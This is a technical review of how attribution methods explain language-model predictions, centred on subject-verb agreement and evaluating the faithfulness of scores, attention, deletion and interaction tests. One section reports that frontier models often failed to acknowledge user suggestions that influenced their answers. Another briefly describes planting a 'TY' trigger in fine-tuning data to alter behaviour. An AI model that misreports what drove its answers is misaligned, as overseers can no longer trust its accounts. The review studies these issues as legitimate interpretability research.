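| Without "keys" | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Without "cabinet" | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

"Cabinet" has a plain score of 4.5 for "are", and "keys" has 2.5. "Cabinet" scores higher because it completes a phrase that a verb can follow. But it supports "is" even more strongly, so its contrastive score is −1.0, while "keys" has 3.5. Subtracting the scores for "is" removes whatever supports both verbs equally. Since "are" and "is" differ mainly in grammatical number, the contrastive scores mostly reflect evidence about number.

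Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Non-contrastive methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", which requires a verb in "-ing". The contrastive method credits "dog" for the choice of "barking" over "crying", and "stop" for the choice of "barking" over "walking".

They tested the methods on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), using twelve sets of minimal pairs. For each set, they wrote a rule to identify the word that determines the correct prediction, such as the subject for verb agreement, and checked how highly each method ranked that word. Contrastive scores matched the rules better than plain scores overall, and plain scores did not always do better than random numbers. In most cases, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the determining word and the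 prediction.

This test assumes that the models use the words a grammarian would pick. If a model relied on the nearest noun instead, a faithful score would credit "cabinet" and fail the test. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, therefore class Yin and Neubig's study among those that examine plausibility. Yin and Neubig also found that contrastive scores helped people guess which of two words GPT-2 preferred. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but not that they are faithful.

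### One prediction and three explanations

Contrastive scores make the alternative output explicit. A baseline is an alternative input, and it affects the scores just as much. Take a model that reads a subject and a verb and outputs 1 if they match in number and 0 otherwise. With 0 for singular and 1 for plural, its function is

$$f(s,v)=1-s-v+2sv$$

The input is plural-plural, as in "keys are", so the output is 1. The Shapley scores depend on the baseline:

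| Baseline (subject, verb) | Output for the baseline | Score of the subject | Score of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Singular, plural | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plural, singular | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, changing the subject to plural first breaks the match with the verb and lowers the output by 1. Changing it second, after the verb, restores the match and raises the output by 1. The subject's score is the average of these, 0, and the verb's score is 0 for the same reason. In the second row, the verb is already plural in the baseline, so only the subject changes and it gets all the credit. In the third row, the subject is already plural, so the verb gets all the credit. Integrated gradients, applied to the formula for $f$, give the same scores.

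The model and the input are the same in every row. Each pair of scores correctly answers a different question: why "keys are" scores as it does compared with "key is", "key are" or "keys is". But someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the model ignores both words, when it depends on nothing else. None of the rows expresses the rule that the two must match, because the scores credit words separately. (Interaction scores, which credit pairs of words, try to fix this.)

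Averaging over baselines still requires choosing how likely each baseline is. If all four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and verb are equally likely, the average is 1/4 for each word. If the baselines come from grammatical text, the subject and verb always match and both averages are 0.

The choice of baseline can determine which word gets the credit, whatever the model does. If the baseline for "The keys to the cabinet" is "The key to the cabinet", completeness requires that "keys" receive the entire difference in output, because no other word changed. If the baseline is "The keys to the cabinets", "cabinet" receives the entire difference for the same reason. In both cases, only the size of the score depends on the model.

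Some versions of the Shapley value replace the baseline with averages over real text that contains the words still present, so the scores also depend on the statistics of that text. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the noun is plural and ignores the word before it, and the text consists of "this key" and "these keys" in equal numbers. The average output is 1/2 when no words are known and 1 when either "these" or "keys" is known. Each word therefore scores 1/4, although the model never uses "these". Baseline Shapley, with "this key" as the baseline, gives 0 to "these" and 1 to "keys".

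Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in practice. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten variables, but the averaging method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. This fault is especially bad in a dispute about grammar and co-occurrence, because the method can credit a prediction to a word that co-occurs with others in the text but that the model does not use.

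Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions. They trace the methods' differences to five choices: what the absence of a feature means, which reference input to use, which path to follow from it, which altered inputs to try, and which quantity to pass back through the network. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Theorems show that some conflict between desirable properties is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices, which makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't determine which choice suits a given question.

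### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like scores because they sum to one over the words and the model already computes them. In 2019 researchers began to dispute whether the weights explain predictions, using networks older than today's language models.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then classified it from an attention-weighted average. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. The average rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of sorting hockey posts from baseball posts. In one negative review, the model gave the highest weight to "waste". Jain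 and Wallace constructed other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the network that normally computes them. An average film review has 179 weights and the model predicts only one number, so it is easy to find another combination that gives nearly the same prediction. Weights can also be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

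Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that, on one news task, a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on a common accuracy measure), so changing the weights there could show little. They then trained whole models to reach the usual predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. When these alternative weights guided a simpler network that looked at each word separately, the network scored 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.905 with ordinary weights. On one of the four tasks, though, the alternative weights worked just as well as the ordinary ones.

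Both sides were partly right. The learned weights are part of the model's computation, so a faithful account of its steps would include them, but they don't measure how much each word matters. One reason is that the network attends to vectors that already mix information from several words, so the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste". In Jain and Wallace's simplest models, which don't mix words before the attention step, the weights' correlation with gradients was much higher, 0.65 on film reviews. A transformer mixes words from its first layer on. Another reason is that a large weight on a vector that favours neither "are" nor "is" has no direct effect on the choice between them.

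*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should measure the importance of input words with attention rather than with methods designed for that purpose. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) took transformers that predict the next token and increased every head's attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, by 16% to 24% on average. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted no better or worse. A larger Llama model showed signs of harm, and the mixed effects on OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model, roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive". However, they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while they observed the lack of effect on behaviour at 40 to 90 tokens.

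Average attention over all heads is therefore a poor explanation, but individual attention connections can still causally affect a model's output. Li and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy on French participles by blocking attention to "que", and Yao and colleagues changed verbs by altering the output of one head. In both cases the evidence came from the intervention and could not have been inferred from the size of the attention weights.

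### Testing scores by deleting words

If human judgement can't show whether scores are faithful, researchers can test the scores on the model instead. They delete the highest-scoring words and measure how much the prediction's probability drops (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and check whether the model still makes the same prediction (sufficiency). If "keys" has the highest score in the cabinet sentence, the model has to continue "The to the cabinet" in the first test and "keys" alone in the second.

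Deleting "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet" leaves "The to the cabinet", which hardly anyone writes. The model's preference for "are" may disappear just because of how the model handles broken text. BERT learned to fill in masked words, so its training text contained gaps, but most current models learned only to continue complete text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unnatural the altered texts were to two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They counted a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the version trained to follow instructions, replacing words with a mask marker made at least 93% of the texts unnatural. Deleting words made 20% to 81% unnatural, depending on which scores were used to pick the words. For a version fine-tuned on the task, no method of replacement made more than 2.3% of the texts unnatural,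 so the problem is more serious for general-purpose models.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead have a second language model rewrite the highest-scoring words so that the text stays fluent but should get a different label. At most 11% of the rewritten texts were unnatural. The better the scores, the fewer words the editor should have to change before Gemma's answer flips. On film-review sentences, with the fine-tuned Gemma and one of the three editors, the average share of the text masked was 33.5% for the gradient norm, 35.5% for removal, 40.5% for gradient times input, 44.6% for random scores and 45.7% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients therefore did worse than random scores, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used zero embeddings as the baseline and approximated the integral with only five steps.

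A fluent rewrite adds evidence as well as removing it. An editor could reverse a review's meaning by replacing a word that had no effect on the original prediction with "never", and a method that had chosen that word would score well on the test. For agreement, the best edit is a simpler one, such as changing "keys" to "key". This keeps the sentence natural and alters little besides number, producing an ordinary minimal pair.

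Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a separate flaw in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives all five words of "The keys to the cabinet" a score of 0.9 keeps 4.5 words on average. One that gives "keys" 0.9 and the others 0.1 keeps 1.3. The undiscriminating method will probably preserve the prediction better, simply because it leaves more of the text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that

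$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share to be kept. All methods then keep equally many words on average. With Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best at sufficiency after the correction.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the chosen words with random sets of the same size. They first calculate how much of the prediction the chosen words preserve:

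$$\frac{s(\text{chosen words})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input gets 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words preserve 79% of the prediction. They beat 92% of random pairs. If words from other texts fill the gaps instead, the score drops to 0.61, the preserved share to 39%, and the win rate to 68%.

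Across seven models and four English tasks, results often depended heavily on how Basu and Chakraborty replaced words. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores for a Llama 3.2 model won 86.4% of comparisons when they deleted the other words, but 42.6% when they filled the gaps. For a Qwen model on the same task, both figures were about 77%. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random words. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. On short film reviews, attention did better than gradients, so the older dispute doesn't make gradients the safe choice.

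The scores also varied among six other languages. With deletion, GPT-2's attention scores won 15.8% of comparisons on French texts and 52.4% on German ones. But on French and German translations of the same English reviews, they won 37.6% and 34.1%, so the original gap must have been due at least partly to the texts. Basu and Chakraborty don't rank the languages.

The comparison with random words is an improvement because it shows when a high score comes merely from damaging the input. Filling the gaps is less convincing as a way to keep text natural, since in the film example it produced "gorgeous a seductive an". Results that agree across two kinds of unnatural text are better evidence than a result from one, but both kinds could share a bias. Basu and Chakraborty also found no correlation between a method's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important, which supports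 treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate.

### A parse tree inside the score

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, changed the Shapley value to take account of grammar. A parser first draws the sentence's dependency tree. The method then adds each word only to certain sets of other words. An allowed set contains everything above some level of the tree plus any selection of words from that level. The score is the average change over the $N_i$ allowed sets that word $i$ can join:

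$$S_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{S\ \text{allowed}}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

In "The keys to the cabinet", "keys" is at the top of the tree. "To" and the first "the" are on the second level, "cabinet" is on the third, and the second "the" is on the fourth. "Keys" can join only the empty set. "Cabinet" can join the empty set and four other sets, all of which contain "keys".

Suppose a model has no grammar and outputs 1 if "keys" and "cabinet" are both present, in any order, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Shapley values give each noun 1/2 because the two have the same effect on the output. SyntaxShap gives "keys" 0, because adding it to the empty set changes nothing, and gives "cabinet" 4/5, because it completes the pair in four of its five sets. This difference comes entirely from the parser, and the scores would be swapped if the parser put "cabinet" above "keys". The scores also add up to 4/5 although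 the output rose by 1, because SyntaxShap does not guarantee completeness.

Amara and colleagues argue that SyntaxShap's scores were often more faithful than those of other methods. They kept the highest-scoring half of the words and measured how much the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens changed, with a smaller change indicating more faithful scores. For Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, the change on a set of general statements was 0.638 with SyntaxShap and 0.786 with sampled Shapley values. For GPT-2, simple removal did better than SyntaxShap, with a change of 0.257 compared with 0.350. The Mistral result is hard to interpret because removal and sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores on all three datasets.

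Even a clear success would not show that the model builds a tree. Words near the top of a dependency tree are usually verbs and main nouns, which help to predict the next word in almost any model, including an n-gram model whose context includes them. Amara and colleagues did not compare their method with one that used trees of the same shape but with the words shuffled. If these trees gave equally faithful scores, the grammar would have contributed nothing. If real trees did better for a transformer but not for a model known to have no syntax, that would be some evidence of structure in the transformer. The structure in the scores is not evidence of this, because the parser produces it for any model.

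### Agreement and validity

A team at Guide Labs has proposed a more precise definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions, which apply to a particular family of interventions, such as removing single words. The first is agreement: the scores must predict what each intervention does to the output. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in a logit and $\hat\Delta\ell$ the change that the scores imply, then

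$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Gradients fail on agreement when the output doesn't change at a steady rate. Deletion fails on validity when the model has never met text with holes in it.

The definition needs to name the interventions because a score can agree with some and not with others. For "These keys" in the earlier example, removing either word alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. Scores of 0 and 0 match the single removals, and scores of 1/2 and 1/2 add up to match the double removal, but no pair of scores matches all three. If all three removals count, the best possible scores are 1/3 and 1/3, which are off by 1/3 for each removal.

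Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives no reason to expect either condition to hold, so they build both into training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring randomly masked words. An input with "keys" masked is therefore the kind of text it was trained on, so masking the word is a valid way to measure its effect on the prediction. The model also passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, and each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

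Training with masks exposes the model to inputs with missing words, but the model can still infer a masked word from its context. If "keys" is masked in "These keys to the cabinet", the word "these" still shows that the missing noun is plural. The model could therefore still predict "are", and "keys" would score close to zero even if the model normally uses the noun to determine the verb's number.

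The same thing happens with a method for ordinary language models. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace deletion with an average over every token that could stand in the position, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The score is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with word } i\text{ unknown})}$$

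Suppose "are" has a probability of 0.6 after a plural noun and 0.1 after a singular one, and the noun in "The (unknown word) to the cabinet" is plural with a probability of 0.4. The average probability of "are" is then $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.3$, so "keys" scores $\log(0.6/0.3)=\log 2\approx0.69$. After "these", the unknown noun is almost certainly plural and the score falls to about zero. The score correctly measures how much information "keys" adds to the other words, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Shilpika and colleagues make no claim about the model's decision process.

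Agreement and validity also concern how changing the input affects the output. Scores that meet both conditions are what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behaviourally faithful for the interventions tested, and they could be so whether the model follows the first noun or finds the subject. Madsen and colleagues set a stricter condition for their concept scores, which must refer to variables that take part in the computation. But their method requires training a new model, so it can't explain what an existing one does with "keys".

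### Models' own statements of what they relied on

A user can also ask a model what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked such statements by asking questions with and without a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once in four tries without it. Statements from eleven frontier models were right 50% to 66% of the time, averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, where guessing gives 50%. Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. Zhou and colleagues then raised the accuracy of four open models to between 85% and 90% by fine-tuning them on statements corrected by this test, so a model can learn to report what its answers depend on, at least for information of this kind.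 The test covers whole pieces of information, not grammatical cues, and Zhou and colleagues point out that it measures dependence, not what happens inside the model. A model might correctly report that "are" depended on "keys" without having access to the rule that connects them.

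## Tests of attribution methods on models with a known grammar

An attribution score for a word is hard to check when nobody knows how the model uses that word. Researchers can instead test an attribution method on a model whose rule they already know, and see whether it gives high scores to the words the rule depends on. They have made such models by setting a network's weights by hand, by training a network until it makes no mistakes on an artificial language, and by planting a shortcut in ordinary training data. When researchers set the weights by hand, they know the rule for certain, but the network is unlike any trained one. A model trained on data with a planted shortcut is realistic, though they know only a small part of its behaviour.

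### Networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four small LSTMs by hand. Two of them decide whether a string of letters contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. The string "aacb" qualifies because of the two a's and the b, and the c is irrelevant. One of these two networks counts letters and completed pairs, and the other imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that changes state with each letter and stores only its current state.

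Both networks classified every string correctly, but their attribution scores differed greatly. On the automaton network, gradient times input credited only the last letter. On the counting network, it gave both a's in "aacb" a score of zero, because removing either one still leaves the subsequence "ab".

Hao then deleted letters in order of their scores, recomputing the scores after each deletion, until no pair remained. The best possible order deletes 42.7% of a string on average, and a random order deletes 96.1%. Integrated gradients deleted 47.5% on the counting network but 94.9% on the automaton. Scoring letters by removing them one at a time led to deleting 61.8% on the counting network and 52.6% on the automaton. The better method therefore depends on the network's mechanism, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

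Some of the failures come from how Hao built the networks. Many internal values fall where the activation functions are almost flat, so gradients vanish. On a network for matching brackets, the gradient methods gave every symbol a score of zero. This problem is presumably less severe in trained networks.

The correct scores are also debatable. A fifth method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. On the counting network, it credited the b in "aacb" but not the a's. Hao counts this as an error because the answer depends on the a's too. But the b raises the counter that decides the output, so the score reflects one of the network's steps.

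### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and an LSTM to classify film reviews and online comments. They made each dataset 20% larger by adding texts in which special tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the label depended on the order of two tokens, and neither token was informative alone.

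They used two checks to confirm that the models relied on these tokens. On new texts where only the tokens indicated the label, a model trained with the shortcut had to classify nearly all the texts correctly, and a model trained without it had to do no better than chance. Models trained with the shortcut averaged over 99.9% accuracy, and those trained without it averaged 50%.

A good attribution method should then give the special tokens the highest scores. The table shows the share of the top one or two places that went to these tokens on short film reviews.

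| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word token as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The gradient norm was best for BERT and worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. Small choices also mattered, as the shares fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 when Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its norm.

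Even perfect highlighting of both tokens in the ordered pair wouldn't reveal the rule, because it doesn't show that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could easily spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

### Scores for pairs of words

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. In its simplest form, it is

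$$I_{ij}=f(x)-f(x_{\neg i})-f(x_{\neg j})+f(x_{\neg ij})$$

where baseline words replace whichever words are missing. For the function that outputs 1 when subject and verb match in number, take the input "keys are" and a baseline in which both are singular. Replacing one word lowers the output to 0, and replacing both restores it to 1, so the interaction is $1-0-0+1=2$. The scores for the separate words were both 0 with this baseline, so the interaction reveals a dependence that they hid.

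If the baseline is a singular subject with a plural verb, replacing the verb changes nothing, so the interaction is $1-0-1+0=0$. Interaction scores therefore depend on the baseline too.

### Nested brackets

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested seven interaction methods on artificial languages whose grammars link particular symbols. They generated correct strings, made corrupted copies, and trained a small LSTM to tell the two apart until it made no mistakes on the training strings or a held-out set. Transformers gave similar results.

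The rank score measures how high each symbol's true partner comes in a ranking of that symbol's interactions with the other symbols. It is 1 if the partner always comes first and 0 if it always comes last. Random interactions score about 0.5.

Jumelet and Zuidema's main test used nested brackets of two types, where "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. Linguists often use this language as a simple model of clauses inside clauses. Three of the methods scored between 0.56 and 0.68 with zero vectors as the baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema then tried a baseline that swaps the bracket types but keeps the nesting, turning "([])" into "[()]". The same three methods scored 0.999 or 1.000 with this baseline.

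The simple formula suggests why this baseline works. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for correct strings and 0 for others. In "([])", swapping one of the outer brackets for a square one makes the string incorrect, and swapping both makes it correct again, so their interaction is $1-0-0+1=2$. For the two opening brackets, the interaction is $1-0-0+0=1$, because the string is still incorrect when both are swapped. A zero vector doesn't represent any bracket, so perfect accuracy on bracket strings doesn't determine how the network responds to a zero vector.

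Choosing such a baseline requires knowing which changes preserve the grammar. For agreement, the equivalent baseline might reverse the number of every noun and verb, turning "The keys to the cabinet are" into "The key to the cabinets is". For a classifier that accepts a sentence only when the verb agrees with the subject, the interaction between "keys" and "are" is then 2, and the interaction between "cabinet" and "are" is 0. A classifier that matched the verb to the first noun would produce the same scores.

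Jumelet and Zuidema also filled the gaps with brackets from real strings that fitted the remaining brackets. This requires less knowledge of the grammar, and the three methods scored 0.956 to 0.991. But no baseline worked well for every method. In a language whose only rule was that the first two symbols must be identical, a method called Archipelago scored 0.24 with baselines from correct strings and 1.00 with baselines from corrupted ones. Integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients twice, scored 1.00 with the first kind and 0.31 with the second.

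### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema next applied four of the methods to RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows what rule RoBERTa uses for this, so they used a parser's dependency tree as the standard. By this standard, each word should interact most strongly with the word it depends on. The table compares the rank scores for brackets and English.

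| Method | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, types swapped | English, zero baseline | English, padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both words at once | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.577 | 0.516 |

The best score in English was 0.757, and the baselines ranked differently than they had on brackets. Zero vectors were a poor baseline for brackets but the best one in English for three of the four methods. Filling the gaps with word sequences sampled from the training text had scored 0.938 on brackets when both symbols were removed at once. The same method scored 0.491 in English, about chance, using sequences from a collection of books.

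A method that succeeds on a small model with a known rule may not succeed on a large model whose rule is unknown. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. They say the English result could mean either that the methods failed to find the grammatical relations RoBERTa uses, or that the methods worked and RoBERTa uses grammatical relations less than expected.

They report a correlation of only 0.14 between a sentence's rank score and the model's prediction of its acceptability, and take this as evidence that the structure they extracted only partly drives the model's judgement. However, a model that relied on the tree would need it to reject bad sentences as well as to accept good ones, so its use of the tree need not rise with acceptability. Noisy interaction scores would also weaken the correlation. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model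 relies on the tree only partly.

A score of 0.757 may also overstate how much grammar the methods found. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) found that interactions between words in GPT-2 and BERT weakened steadily with distance. Words are often close to the words they depend on, so a method that ranked pairs only by closeness would score above 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema don't report a comparison with such a method.

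Singhvi and colleagues did control for distance. In BERT, words that were closer in the dependency tree still interacted more strongly, but this relationship was much weaker in GPT-2. They suggest that BERT's interactions are more hierarchical. But they had no known rule for either model, so again, GPT-2 may use less syntax, or the method may detect less of the syntax it uses.

### Does perfect accuracy prove the intended rule?

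Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a model with perfect accuracy "must rely solely on the grammatical rules" of its language. This claim is too strong, because researchers measure accuracy only on a sample of inputs.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 numbers. The models reached 100% accuracy on random lists, but learned one of two algorithms depending on their starting weights. Removing the second attention layer made no difference in some models but reduced accuracy to about zero in the others.

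The models that didn't need the second layer failed on longer lists and on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 5 to 20 in mixed order, which random sampling hardly ever produces. The two-layer solutions succeeded on both. (When the task was to find the smallest number, the simpler solution worked better on longer lists, so simplicity doesn't show which algorithm is right.) Jumelet and Zuidema's held-out strings came from the same generator as their training strings, so their tests could have missed similar failures on other kinds of strings.

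Testing only on familiar types of sentence can also hide such differences. Qin and colleagues found that in some training runs, accuracy stayed steady on familiar sentence types but kept rising and falling on new ones. The models in these runs were switching between a hierarchical rule and one based on word order.

Even if a model's output were correct on every possible string, it would not show which algorithm the model uses. The textbook way to check nested brackets is with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, of which only the latest matters. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that certain two-layer transformers can predict brackets optimally without attending to that latest bracket. A completed pair does not affect what may come next, so the essential requirement is that its two brackets cancel each other's effects.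 Attention spread evenly over the whole string can meet this requirement. The transformers that Wen and colleagues trained reached at least 97% accuracy, and most did not show the attention pattern of a stack.

With the swapped-bracket baseline, the three successful methods use only the network's outputs on strings of brackets. Two networks with the same outputs on all those strings would get the same interaction scores, even if only one contained a stack. The perfect rank scores can therefore establish at most that the interaction scores are behaviourally faithful.

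### Known answers in newer models

The models in these tests are older and much smaller than today's assistants. More recent work has made hand-built networks more realistic. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses transformers whose weights are compiled from short programs, then trained further to resemble those of an ordinary model while keeping the known circuit. This avoids the extreme values in Hao's networks, but *MIB* (2025) notes that the tasks are still relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand.

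Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Because they knew these units, they could check whether other methods recovered them. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. This is a reason to be cautious about features from sparse autoencoders, such as the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found. But the result is about the model's parts, and nobody knows what grammatical rule this model follows either.

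Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, made minimal pairs by inserting or deleting words that express sentiment, then scored autoencoder features in the smallest GPT-2. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores achieved 0.792 in identifying the effect of insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. This could be a problem for studying agreement, because several models mark plural nouns and represent singular nouns by the absence of that mark.

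Researchers have also planted shortcuts in larger models to test a different kind of attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) added the trigger "TY" to 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and changed the sentiment of the responses in those examples. Gradient-based methods did poorly at tracing the resulting behaviour to the altered examples, while a method based on the model's internal representations found nearly all of them.

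Tests of input-word attribution scores on large models still rely mostly on removing words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests models with up to 32 billion parameters by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, which has the same weakness as deleting them.

Researchers could adapt Bastings and colleagues' protocol to grammar by fine-tuning two copies of a large model on invented verbs that agree with the subject in one copy's training data and with the nearest noun in the other's. They could then use new sentences to check that each copy had learned its rule. When the copies choose a verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a faithful method should attribute the choice to "keys" in the first copy and to "cabinet" in the second.

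## Why the same evidence can support incompatible explanations

When researchers already know a model's rule, they can check an explanation against it. For an ordinary language model they don't know the rule, so they have to pick out the right explanation from the evidence alone. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the available data. Researchers now apply the same standard to explanations, calling one identifiable if no incompatible explanation fits the evidence equally well. Attribution scores, circuits and interventions can all fail to meet this standard.

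### An impossibility theorem for attribution scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can learn from a feature's score about how the model responds when that feature changes slightly, for example whether the output would rise or fall. The user must choose between two candidate behaviours, $g_0$ and $g_1$, from the score alone.

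The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, have both properties.

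Suppose the user has some rule for turning a score into a choice, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly chooses $g_0$, taken at its lowest over all models that behave like $g_0$. Sensitivity is the same for $g_1$. For every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the score achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

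The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the region the user is asking about. Second, the class of models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that region with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Words are discrete, but integrated gradients treats a word as a vector of continuous numbers, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features.

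The proof works by changing the model where the user isn't looking. Take a model whose output depends only on feature $j$. Linearity and completeness then fix the score:

$$\Phi_j=g(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$$

The first term is the output at the current value $x_j$. The second is the average output over the baseline, which depends partly on values far from $x_j$. Changing the function $f$ at those distant values can give the score any value, while $f$ stays the same near $x_j$.

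For example, suppose one number $t$ in the embedding of "keys" is 1, its baseline value is 0, and the output is the model's support for "are". In one model the support is $t$. In another it rises from 0 to 1.5 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls as $2-t$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so $t$ gets a score of 1 in both. But raising $t$ slightly above 1 would make "are" more likely in the first model and less likely in the second.

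Training might never produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. They proved that for the very simple functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained small networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did better on some of the tables but not on the images. None of these networks processed language, so the experiments don't show how often scores for words are misleading in practice.

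Despite the theorem, gradients reliably show the effect of a small enough change. An attribution method can also reliably measure the effect of replacing one particular word if the baseline differs only in that word, but running the model on both sentences gives the same number.

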